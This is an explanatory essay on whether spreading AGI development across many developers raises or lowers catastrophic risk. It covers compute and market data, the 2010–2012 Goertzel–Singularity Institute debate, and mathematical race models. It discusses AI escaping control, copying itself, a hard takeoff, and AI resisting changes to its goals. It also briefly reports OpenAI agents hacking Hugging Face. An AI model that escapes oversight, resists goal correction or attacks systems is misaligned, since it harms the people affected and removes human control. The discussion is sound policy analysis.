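# Whether decentralizing AGI development lowers or raises catastrophic risk

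## What is to be decentralized, and which catastrophes are feared

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can do. Since about 2010, the people who want to build it and the people who study its dangers have argued over how many parties should develop it. Some think the world is safer if many do, and others think it is safer if few do, at least until somebody knows how to make such systems reliably safe. Both sides are arguing about catastrophic risk, which here means the chance of mass death, a lasting loss of human control over AI, or lasting tyranny.

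The argument for decentralizing AGI is that it would prevent a dangerous concentration of power. Until now, rulers have needed soldiers, officials and workers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. A company or state with AGI may not need them, and if nobody else has anything comparable, nobody can stop it from doing what it likes or from imposing an honest mistake on everyone. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute calls preventing such a concentration of power the clearest argument for releasing models openly, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review. People who want to keep AGI in few hands argue that if millions of people have a sufficiently capable system, a few of them will want to kill with it, and nobody can take back what they have downloaded. Developers who fear that a competitor will overtake them will also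 test less. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), which Seger wrote with colleagues, argues that for some models of the near future the risks of release might be extreme enough to outweigh the benefits. Most participants in the debate agree that both dangers exist but disagree about which is larger.

### Five things that can be spread

They also differ, often without noticing, over what "decentralization" means. The word has covered at least five things:

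- Research ideas, meaning the papers, algorithms and training methods from which others can build systems of their own, slowly and with effort.
- Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which are enough to run it. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. With a closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, outsiders can only send requests to the developer's service.
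- Computing power: the specialized chips on which developers train models and on which everybody runs them.
- The number of frontier developers, the organizations that build the most capable models of the moment.
- Control over what people use AGI for, including who may have it and who can switch it off.

Control is the easiest of these to confuse with the rest. It could be shared even with a single developer, if that developer answered to a parliament, and concentrated even with ten, if they all answered to one government. *AI's new gatekeepers* (Li, July 2026) describes governments that increasingly want a say in when frontier systems are released, who gets access and which capabilities stay restricted. A government can have all of that without training a model itself.

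Sharing technical knowledge can itself take several forms. In *Clopen AI*, the AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna (2016) argued that there is no single scale from secret to open. She judged papers and data fairly safe to share, because it is hard to reconstruct working code from them, but thought publishing everything would be extremely unsafe. She suggested publishing the part of an AGI's code that defines its objective and withholding the part that pursues it, so that outsiders could check the objective without being able to run the system.

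A release from November 2026 shows how much these things can differ. The Chinese company Moonshot AI put the weights of its flagship model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported. Anyone may download them, but the model has 2.8 trillion parameters. The Chinese technology reporter 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重*, put the files at about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 after heavy compression, which is still too large for a home computer to run. A business could use a single server. The chipmaker AMD calculated that one with eight of its MI355X chips can hold Kimi K3, the model from which Moonshot made K3.1 Pro, with more than a quarter of the memory to spare. Serving many customers takes more, and the analysis firm SemiAnalysis lists Moonshot's recommendation as 64 chips or more. Outsiders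 can also adapt the model. The company Applied Compute has published its methods for training Kimi K3 further, including one that cuts the number of chips per copy by about 40%.

Training a successor takes far more computing power than running a released model. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) puts the training of a smaller model, which uses 33 billion of its parameters for each piece of text it processes, at about 70 days on 512 Nvidia B200 chips. A single server with eight chips of similar speed would need about twelve years for the same work. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion parameters at a time. The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters used at a time multiplied by the amount of text, so training a model of Kimi's size on the same text would take that server nearly forty years. Moonshot has therefore spread the weights and, because it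 cannot recall them, much of the control over their use, but not the means of making the next model. Its users will get that model only if Moonshot decides to release it.

### Four catastrophes

Misuse is deliberate harm that people do with the help of AI, such as a terrorist group designing a pathogen or criminals shutting down a power grid. Critics' simplest argument against open weights is that the developer of a closed model can screen requests and shut down accounts, while a downloaded model runs without those controls. Few defenders of openness deny that wider access helps some attackers. They dispute how much a model adds to what attackers could already find or do, and note that defenders get the same tools. Newsroom America reports that after OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used an open model to analyze the attack because its questions triggered the security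 filters of closed models. The two sides also disagree about the burden of proof. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that the law should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only where they pose an unacceptable risk that no less burdensome measure can reduce.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against human interests in ways people cannot stop. Critics expect decentralization to make this more likely, because each additional developer is another chance of failure and because competition shortens testing. Krakovna warned that if someone released all the code for an AGI, anyone with enough computing power could run it, and it would be hard to shut down or keep from copying itself across the internet. Advocates expect decentralization to make loss of control less likely. One possible benefit of open models, according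 to CSET, a technology-policy center at Georgetown University, is that more people can find and fix their flaws. Advocates also argue that several independent AI systems could hold a dangerous one in check.

Whether having more developers raises or lowers the risk from loss of control depends on whether the other systems can contain one that escapes. Suppose five developers each have a 5% chance of losing control of their system, independently of one another. If one escaped system is enough for a catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, compared with 5% for a single developer. If the other systems can always contain a failure, so that catastrophe requires all five to fail, the chance is 0.05⁵, or about one in three million. This second figure is far too low for real developers, who copy one another's methods and so share one another's mistakes. Whether containment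 works depends in turn on what writers on security call the offense-defense balance, which is how easy it is to do harm with a technology compared with preventing that harm. Much of the argument about misuse also depends on this balance.

On war between rivals, the two sides can draw opposite conclusions from the same fact. One risk of open models, according to CSET, is that they may help adversaries of the United States keep pace in AI. Someone who trusts in a balance of power would see this as a benefit, because states of similar strength deter each other, whereas a state that sees its rival about to pull permanently ahead has a reason to attack while it still can. Critics answer that narrow leads leave no time for caution, and that the number of possible fights grows faster than the number of contenders, since two powers make one pair and five make ten. Both arguments concern how many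 states have frontier systems and how far apart those states are, more than who holds a model's weights.

Most advocates of decentralization are motivated by the fear that a person, company or state will use AI to gain a dominance that others cannot check, and then make it permanent. Most critics accept that more developers and wider access would work against this, but doubt that they would be enough. A citizen with free model weights and one rented server cannot compete with a company that has a million chips, and a race among many developers can still end with one winner, possibly the least careful of them. Some critics would also accept a single authority at the top of the world order, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "singleton", because it could be democratic.

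### How concentrated development is in late 2026

The field has opened up when measured by the number of developers. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* counts 47 developers of language models for cognitive tasks such as reasoning and coding in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. The number of developers offering the best performance available at some price rose from two to eight over three years, and a model typically holds that position for only a few months.

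Far fewer developers build the most capable models. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) published a new version of its capability index on October 27, models from Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, while Google's best model scored 50 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46. The research group Epoch AI finds that American developers have built every frontier model since 2023, with Chinese models seven months behind on average. It also finds that the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by about four months since January 2026. The financial gap is wider than the gap in capability. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

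For computing power the answer depends on whether one asks who uses the chips or who owns them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates use by the five largest American developers at the end of 2025, with Nvidia's H100 chip as the unit:

| Developer | Computing power used (H100 equivalents, median estimate) | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
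| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's working total at about 16 million and concludes that the five probably used less than half of it. Ownership is more concentrated. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic, the firms with the strongest models, own very little and depend on renting from such companies, several of which are also their rivals. Anthropic has agreed to rent a whole data center, Colossus 1, from its competitor xAI, now part of SpaceX.

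The leading developers may soon use more than half of the world's AI computing power. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in 2025, while the world's stock tripled. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together started from 20% and kept up that pace, they would have about 80% within five years. That is an illustration, not a forecast. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, does forecast that the two companies will control most of the world's usable AI computing power by 2028, as the Chinese financial outlet 华尔街见闻 reported in *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) treats the question as open. It lays out four futures for the AI market, including one in which the cost of training capable models falls sharply and more companies catch up to the frontier.

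### Roots before 2010

People argued in much the same way about nanotechnology before they argued about AGI. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler imagined machines that build copies of themselves molecule by molecule, and warned that runaway replicators could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days" (quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*). One defence he proposed was the sealed assembler lab, a microscopic workshop enclosed by a much larger wall. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, explains that a researcher could build anything inside it, even something deliberately dangerous, but get only information out. Such labs would let many people experiment without anyone having to trust them. Another defence was the "active shield", an automated system that would fight hostile replicators much as an immune system fights microbes. This idea appealed to the Extropians,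 a largely libertarian circle of technology enthusiasts that formed in California in the late 1980s and distrusted central control on principle. On their mailing list in August 1997, Anders Sandberg said that in a world with nanotechnology he would invest in several active shields and make each slightly different from everybody else's. Bostrom (1997), in *Re: Hanson antiproliferation method?*, quoted him and asked if anybody knew of work on whether such shields were feasible against an enemy with nanotechnology.

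Sandberg was counting on many defenders, while Bostrom asked whether defence was possible at all. From 2010 onward, their successors had the same disagreement about AGI, though disputes that looked alike were often about different things. Four questions help to tell them apart: what each side wanted to spread or concentrate, which catastrophe it feared most, how its opponents replied, and what has happened since that bears on who was right.

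## Goertzel against the Singularity Institute, 2010–2012

In 2008 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel co-founded OpenCog, a project to build AGI as open-source software, which anyone may read, copy and change. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, provided part of the initial funding, and Goertzel was for a time its director of research. The Institute aimed to prevent a catastrophe from what the mathematician I. J. Good called an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, describe this as a process in which machines become smart enough to make themselves smarter, find further improvements, and leave human intelligence far behind.

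The Institute's answer was "Friendly AI", a term its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had introduced in 2001 for advanced AGI that acts for the benefit of people. As the Institute used the term, a Friendly AI would have a goal that was good for people and would keep that goal however often it rewrote itself. Its designers would need a proof of this, or something close to one, before they switched it on. Good intentions and good behaviour in tests would not be enough. Goertzel did not think anyone could meet that standard or needed to.

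### The "Scary Idea"

Goertzel published *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* on October 29, 2010, in reply to commenters on his blog who said they hoped OpenCog would fail because it would otherwise kill everybody. The website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies also carried the full text. Goertzel granted that AGI could wipe out humanity, but rejected the stronger claim that developing advanced AGI without a provably safe design is "highly likely to lead to an involuntary end for the human race".

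He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding a clear argument for this, so he put one together himself. It has four premises:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about people. Goertzel found this plausible but was not convinced, since great intelligence might bring with it some sense of connection to other beings.
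2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values would soon drift towards something that had little respect for them. Goertzel thought human values were fairly robust, because they already take many forms and have changed throughout history.
3. Once an AGI reaches a certain level, a "hard takeoff" is fairly likely, meaning self-improvement so fast that people have little hope of stopping it. Goertzel thought this possible, at odds he could not estimate, but very unlikely until some system had plainly matched a highly intelligent human. He expected the road to that point to be gradual.
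4. A hard takeoff from any design that is not provably Friendly will very likely produce an AGI that does not respect people's right to exist. Goertzel had no strong view of the probability and expected researchers to learn more about it by experimenting with early systems.

Goertzel accepted that the conclusion follows if the premises are true. His best objection to the first premise appears in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), a written exchange with Luke Muehlhauser, then the Institute's executive director. Goertzel pointed out that nobody is proposing to build a random mind. He proposed to give an AGI a friendly-looking set of goals and a roughly humanlike architecture, and then to raise it among people. This seems right, but the argument then depends more on the second premise, and on whether an AGI would be safe enough if its builders aimed at human values and only came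 close.

Readers of LessWrong, the forum associated with Yudkowsky, argued over whether intelligence leads to kindness. One commenter on Goertzel's essay maintained that beyond a certain point an intelligent system needs empathy, because without it the system loses the gains from long cooperation with others. Economists find that you can gain from trading even with a partner who is worse at everything. Other commenters replied that this holds only if you can't take the partner apart and make something more productive from the pieces, and that a superintelligence could do so.

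Goertzel also doubted that anyone could supply the proof the Institute wanted. A proof about a real machine rests on physics, which physicists keep revising, and on an exact definition of "friendly", which nobody has. He suspected that any AGI able to run on affordable computers would be partly unpredictable. He thought one of his own designs, GOLEM, might be provably safe, but it would need far too much computation to build. If he was right, requiring a proof would prevent anyone from building AGI, which he thought people needed to cure diseases and to help them survive their other technologies.

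Goertzel worried far more about "nasty humans" using early AGI systems for massive destruction than about a hard takeoff. This fear is awkward for the founder of an open-source project, because anyone can download the code, including the people he feared.

### The case for open development

Goertzel and Joel Pitt, a colleague on OpenCog, took up this difficulty in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012). They asked whether open or closed development is safer. They used "open development" to mean sharing research ideas and source code, as with the Linux operating system.

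They started from a distrust of self-appointed elites who claim to know what is best for everyone, even if the members are "genuine saints". Goertzel had encountered such a claim himself. In an interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, he recalled that Yudkowsky once visited his company, Webmind, to urge it to stop its work, and that Yudkowsky believed at the time that he alone knew how to build a safe superintelligence.

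Even a trustworthy group may lose control of its work. Outsiders can seize a secret project by force or subvert its leaders, and a member can defect for money, for power or after a quarrel. Goertzel and Pitt thought no group's confidence that it was immune to such things should be taken very seriously. They were probably right, but this supports their case less than they wanted. Even a secret that leaks after three years keeps other people from using it until then, and that delay would help a developer who needs time to make a system safe.

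Bill Hibbard, an emeritus scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, worried most that AI would allow a small group to dominate everybody else. In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), he called this the political risk and distinguished it from the technical risk that AI escapes all human control. He pictured an AI that understands the values of its rich and powerful owners perfectly well and serves them at the expense of the rest of humanity. A web page on which Goertzel collected the case for open AI points readers to Hibbard's 2008 paper "Open Source AI" and to a petition for transparent AI that accompanied an article by Hibbard, Goertzel and others.

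Hibbard feared an AI that reliably does what a few owners want. A technical solution to Friendly AI would not remove that risk, and might make it worse by making such an AI possible. His remedy in the dialogue was public education and democratic control, so he mainly wanted to spread control of AI. Muehlhauser shared the worry and was not sure whether this problem or the technical one was harder. But he doubted that the public could make wise decisions about anything so complicated, and added that experts might do no better.

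Besides being harder to capture, an open project might produce a better system. Goertzel and Pitt had great respect for collective intelligence and cited the open-source programmers' maxim that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." Outside programmers and theorists cannot find flaws in code or designs they have never seen. Open review works for ordinary software because most bugs do limited damage before somebody reports them and they are fixed. It would not work for a flaw that appears only once a system is too powerful to correct. It also works best on things people can read. OpenCog was meant to hold part of its knowledge as explicit logical statements, but the abilities of today's language models lie in billions of numerical weights, which nobody can check by reading them.

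As for nasty humans, Goertzel and Pitt observed that knowledge about many very dangerous technologies is already public, yet the many existing terrorist groups hardly use it. They thought the reason was sociological: people who join such groups can seldom turn published science into a working machine. They said nobody could tell how strong this protection was.

This observation may have been strong in 2012, but its strength depends on how hard it is to turn public knowledge into a working device, and an AGI would be good at helping with that. Researchers have tried to measure in trials whether the AI systems built since then already help unskilled attackers. The observation also applies better to published ideas than to a finished program, which a person can run without understanding it.

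Goertzel and Pitt concluded only that the open approach is "probably preferable". They said that there were qualitative reasons on both sides and that nobody could weigh them rigorously. They also conceded that terrorists or other malevolent people might copy an open AGI project and turn it into something terribly destructive.

Goertzel and Pitt also wanted many people to have a say in an AGI's goals, which open code does not ensure by itself. Yudkowsky had proposed that a program should work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, and that an AGI should then pursue the result, which he called "coherent extrapolated volition". Goertzel and Pitt thought people should do this work themselves. They imagined online discussions in which opponents would explore possible futures together until each side found enough of its own view in the outcome, modeled on a method that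 had helped to end apartheid peacefully. They admitted that building and popularizing such tools before the first powerful AGI arrived would be a considerable challenge.

Although they distrusted central power, one of their suggestions was an "AGI Nanny", a system of at least human intelligence that would watch and police the world, prevent anyone from creating more advanced AGI too early, and give up control when people understood enough to proceed. This comes close to a singleton in Bostrom's sense. They themselves raised the obvious problems of how such a system could come to power ethically and what would happen if it misbehaved.

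### AGI sooner, and no bans

Goertzel and Pitt wanted serious work on AGI to start as soon as possible, while computers were still weak. Because hardware and programming tools keep improving, they expected the same ideas about AGI to produce results faster in 2022 than in 2012, and faster again in 2032. Developers who start early make slow progress, which gives them time to study each stage and work out the ethics. If serious work waits until computers are powerful, people who care little about ethics may be able to rush ahead by brute force.

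Muehlhauser disagreed, telling Hibbard in their dialogue that research on AGI's capabilities merely brings forward the date by which somebody must have solved the safety problems. Starting early makes the growth in capabilities more gradual, but it also brings that deadline closer. Which effect matters more depends on how much people can learn about safety from early, weak systems. Goertzel expected to learn nearly everything that way, while the Institute expected to learn much less because a system that is safe while it is weak may not be safe when it is strong.

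The argument is out of date, because AGI did not arrive while computers were slow, and the largest developers now have enough computing power that brute force is no longer hypothetical. Goertzel still favours speed, but for another reason. Shapira asked whether he would halve the time every group needs for its next breakthrough. He said yes, because he expected his own group to be first either way, but any developer that trusts itself more than its rivals can give the same reason.

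Goertzel and Pitt argued that a ban would not work either, whether it came before or after an "AGI Sputnik moment", an achievement that makes it obvious to politicians and the public that useful human-level AGI is near. Before such a moment, a government would have to separate AGI research from the ordinary AI in search engines, trading systems and military logistics. A workshop of a dozen AGI experts had recently tried to devise tests of progress towards AGI and had reached no definitive conclusion. After a Sputnik moment, some countries might ban the work, but others would continue for the economic gains, and the technology would move faster than the negotiations. A treaty that countries broke in secret could be worse than none, since it would shift the work from cooperating countries to "rogue nations" that might care less about ethics.

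Goertzel and Pitt added that monitoring AGI development would be next to impossible, because other countries can detect nuclear tests from a distance but can't detect programming that way. This fairly described OpenCog, which ran mostly on one machine at a time. It fits the frontier systems of 2026 less well, because their developers train them in data centers so large that outsiders such as Epoch AI can estimate how many chips each company uses. Governments could probably enforce a limit on the largest training runs more easily than Goertzel and Pitt supposed, though the limit would not affect models that people have already downloaded.

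Muehlhauser agreed that slowing AGI down would be very hard, but did not agree that it was impossible. In the dialogue, he suggested to Hibbard that a few people did the most promising work, and that changing some of their minds might delay key insights by years or decades. Scientists had changed course before, as when Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience. Muehlhauser also considered having governments treat superintelligence as a weapon of mass destruction, but worried that this could set off an arms race. Persuading key researchers works only while there are few of them, and once capable code is public, the next insight may come from someone outside that group.

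### Rare safe designs and a decisive first AGI

Goertzel and Pitt reported that by 2012 the Institute preferred closed approaches to AGI. Muehlhauser did not argue about source code in either dialogue, but the preference follows from his arguments that few of the AGI designs people might build are safe and that the first superintelligent AGI determines what happens to everyone.

Muehlhauser thought safe designs were rare because of what Bostrom calls convergent instrumental goals. An AI with almost any goal can better achieve it by acquiring resources and preventing changes to that goal. He told Hibbard that human extinction is therefore the common result of billions of different goals a superintelligence might have. He compared getting the first superintelligence to learn human values and act on them to making the first atomic bomb explode in the shape of an elephant.

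Hibbard thought this too pessimistic, because a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity could also learn what people value. Muehlhauser replied in the dialogue that the ability to learn human values gives a machine no reason to serve them. A programmer who wants a machine to serve human values must first decide who counts as a human, what counts as a value, and how to combine the wishes of people who disagree.

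He explained why the first attempt would be final by describing a genie that will return in fifty years, demand a single goal, and enforce it throughout the universe forever. If nobody has a goal ready, the genie will take the first coherent one that anyone utters.

Together, these points make openness look dangerous. Suppose any project needs five years to build a working AGI, and a careful project needs two more to make it safe. If the careful project works in secret and a careless one starts three years later, the careful project finishes in year seven and the careless one in year eight. If the careful project publishes its code as it goes, the careless one can copy it, skip the safety work, and finish in year five. A mathematical model of such races appeared in 2013.

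Muehlhauser said he was very worried about AGI that serves a narrow group, but just as worried about altruistic builders who do not take unintended consequences seriously enough. Even if terrorists are poor engineers, then, that does not answer the Institute's concern. The Institute had in mind someone closer to a gifted, well-meaning programmer with a copy of OpenCog, or to Goertzel himself, and Goertzel was well aware of this.

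If either condition fails, the case for secrecy becomes much weaker. If most designs that sensible people would build are safe, a careless project will probably not do great harm, and the remaining dangers are misuse and concentrated power. If the first AGI does not determine everything that follows, others may be able to contain the harm from a bad one. Most of the dispute over openness comes from Goertzel's disagreement with the Institute about these two conditions.

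Goertzel proposed what he called the Interdependency Thesis, which says that in practice a system's intelligence and its goals depend heavily on each other. He was responding to Bostrom, who holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, and that it is probably easier to build a superintelligence that cares only about the decimals of pi than one that cares about human welfare. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), Goertzel granted that a machine devoted to pi might be possible in principle, but thought that in the real world it would very likely lose such an idiotic goal and pursue another. He had no proof of this, and even a proof would not be enough, because the machine's new goal may still not be human welfare.

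On the second condition, Goertzel and Pitt put their hope in a community of AGIs with similar ethics and roughly equal power. If one began to act unethically, the others could correct it. They compared this to BitTorrent and Bitcoin, networks that keep working as long as most of the participating computers follow the rules. But they conceded that such a community would not protect against a member whose ethics changed during a hard takeoff. They could only hope that member would find it difficult to take over enough of the others' resources before the rest responded.

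Neither side could offer much more than intuition. In the first part of their exchange, Muehlhauser acknowledged that the Scary Idea was a common view at the Institute but that "a clear, formal argument for it has never been published", at least not to his satisfaction. Goertzel admitted that he could not fully justify his belief that OpenCog would turn out benevolent if people raised it properly. He concluded that a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, but stopping somebody else's takes an ironclad argument or a lot of hysteria. This is a fair account of how most projects get permission, but a poor rule for a project whose failure would kill people who never agreed to it.

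Some of Goertzel's later statements lean towards the Institute's view. He told Shapira that he has a reasonably rigorous argument that a compassionate and well-designed AGI would stay compassionate as it improved itself, but that he has not convinced himself that a nasty one would become kind. If so, a great deal depends on who builds the first one. He also expects a massive increase in capability within six to twelve months of the first human-level AGI. Chinese developers have been seven months behind the leader on average. A runner-up with that lag would reach human level at about the time the leader was moving far beyond it, so the two would lack the rough equality that a community of AGIs needs.

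Goertzel has not changed his conclusion. His *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that decentralized development is "technically safer" as well as fairer, because a system that thousands or millions of different people help to build and govern is less likely to end up with a narrow and destructive goal. He took the success of training in shaping language models' behaviour as a hint that AI can learn human values, though it is unclear whether a far more capable system would retain what it was taught. His greatest fear now is that alarm about AGI will drive the work underground to the least scrupulous developers, or lead to regulation that hands control to a small elite.

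## A model of teams racing to build AGI, 2013

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first AGI. The Singularity Institute worried about builders who did not understand the danger, but in this model each team knows exactly how much risk its shortcuts create. Every team would also lose everything in a disaster. The teams take shortcuts anyway, because precautions slow them down and they do not want to lose the race. Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute published the paper as a technical report, and a journal version followed in 2016.

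The model is about the number of developers. The catastrophe in it is that the first AGI turns out not to be safe.

### The rules of the race

- Each team has a capability, c, which measures how good it is at building AGI. It lies between 0 and some maximum, µ, and every value in that range is equally likely.
- Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution).
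- A team's score is c − s. The team with the highest score wins by building the first AGI, and nothing the others do matters after that.
- The winner's AGI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the other teams. A team with no enmity does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe AGI is as bad as a disaster.

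Taking every precaution lowers a team's score by one point, so µ measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. If µ is 0.1, the worst team can beat the best by skipping little more than a tenth of its precautions. If µ is 10, a weak team usually can't beat a strong one even by skipping all of them.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. They suggested that real teams might reach it gradually, each cutting its precautions a little in response to the others' cuts.

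### How much safety a lead can buy

Suppose every team can see the others' capabilities. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability over the runner-up, and s the leader's safety. To overtake, the runner-up must reduce its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its AGI would then work with a probability of about s − Δ, so that is what overtaking is worth to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up therefore holds back as long as

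s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader takes as many precautions as it can without tempting the runner-up to overtake. Its safety is Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. The runner-up gets 0.2 from overtaking and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 from holding back, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader raised its safety to 0.5, the runner-up could win with a safety of almost 0.3. It would then get almost 0.3 from winning but only 0.25 from letting the leader win, so it would overtake, and the resulting AGI would be more dangerous than if the leader had kept its safety at 0.4.

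Adding teams raises the risk here, even though only the winner can cause a disaster, because it shrinks the leader's average lead. When n teams have capabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and µ, the average gap between the best two is µ/(n + 1). If µ is no larger than e, the average chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)). With full enmity (e = 1) and capabilities between 0 and 1, that chance is n/(n + 1), or 67% for two teams and 83% for five.

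Halving the enmity to 0.5 lowers the risk to 42% for two teams and 67% for five. Halving the enmity among five teams therefore helps about as much as removing three of them. These percentages depend heavily on µ, which nobody has measured, so they shouldn't be read as forecasts. If µ is 5 and enmity is full, the risk is 19% for two teams and 39% for five.

A leader that publishes its methods or weights shrinks its lead. Publishing may also reduce enmity, and Armstrong and colleagues listed sharing technologies and discoveries among the ways to do so. But under this formula, if publication cuts the lead from 0.2 to 0.05, enmity has to fall from 0.5 to 0.125 to keep the leader's safety at 0.4. Bostrom later argued that openness takes away a leader's option of pausing.

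### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also modeled teams that know less. In one version, no team knows even its own capability, much as researchers in 2013 knew their budgets but not how hard AGI would be. All teams choose the same level of safety, µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. A small cut in safety improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the cut makes disaster more likely only if that team wins, which happens one time in n, so each team has less reason to be careful when there are more teams.

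In another version, each team knows its own capability and nobody else's. A team with capability x then chooses a safety of x/(en − e + 1), again up to 1, so weak teams take the most risk. With capabilities between 0 and 1, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% |
| 1 | Only its own | 67% | 83% |
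| 1 | Everybody's | 67% | 83% |
| 0.5 | Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| 0.5 | Only its own | 56% | 72% |
| 0.5 | Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

Risk is always lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals', which Armstrong and colleagues called "the curse of too much information". At the lower enmity in the table, teams that know their rivals' capabilities as well as their own are safer than teams that know only their own, because a team that can see it has a comfortable lead takes fewer risks. At full enmity the two cases are equally risky in the table, and keeping capabilities private is safer once µ is above 1.

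More teams lower the risk only when each team knows just its own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners. A disaster then requires a weak winner, and a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too, which becomes less likely with each team that joins. With an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72% when µ is 1, but lowers it from 3% to 1.3% when µ is 5.

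This does little to support decentralization, because it applies only where the risk is already low and the teams do not know how good their rivals are. Armstrong and colleagues thought splitting teams up would be useful only in very specific situations, and that somebody would have to ensure the new teams did not remember each other's capabilities. They preferred to encourage groups to merge, an idea that also appears in later proposals for a single national project.

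### What later models change

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, called this a strong assumption, since research involves luck, and replaced it with a probability. In their model, two states compete, and a number called "decisiveness" sets how much a better score improves the chance of winning. A state that is half a point ahead wins 62% of the time when decisiveness is 1 and 99% of the time when it is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then greatly improves a state's chance of winning.

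Luck also weakens the curse of information. Two states that can see each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart and race less hard, or that they are close and drop their precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the first effect is larger unless the race is highly decisive, so the race is usually safer when states can see each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own. In their model, the loser's precautions also affect the chance of disaster. The more these count relative to the winner's, the more dangerous the race becomes, because each state alone bears the burden of its own caution while both benefit from it. This fits AGI better than the original rule that only the winner's precautions count, because developers who come second do not stop, and their systems can fail too.

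Neither model includes the main benefit that advocates of decentralization expect. Each race has one winner, so adding teams can never produce the balance of power among AGIs that Goertzel and Pitt hoped for. The models represent the fear of tyranny only as enmity, which is close to 1 for a team that expects its rival to use AGI to rule the world. That fear makes the modeled race more dangerous, whether or not it is justified. The models therefore give a good reason to worry about competition, but they can't show that competition is worse than monopoly because they leave out the harms of monopoly.

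Armstrong and colleagues also had every team choose its precautions only once. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, let two states decide in each period whether to deploy a technology now or wait until they understand it better. They found that a close race is sometimes safer than an unequal one. A state that is hopelessly behind gives up, and one that has caught up has room to be careful. But a state that is somewhat behind, and hates its rival enough, may cut corners because that is its only way to win. In the 2013 model, by contrast, a larger lead always means more safety. The title finding of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some support for Stafford and colleagues.

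Stafford and colleagues also found that safety research can raise the total risk. If a dangerous version of a technology becomes somewhat safer, a state that would have waited may decide to deploy it. Further improvements reliably help only when the technology is already fairly safe. Higher enmity never made the race in their model safer, which agrees with the 2013 result.

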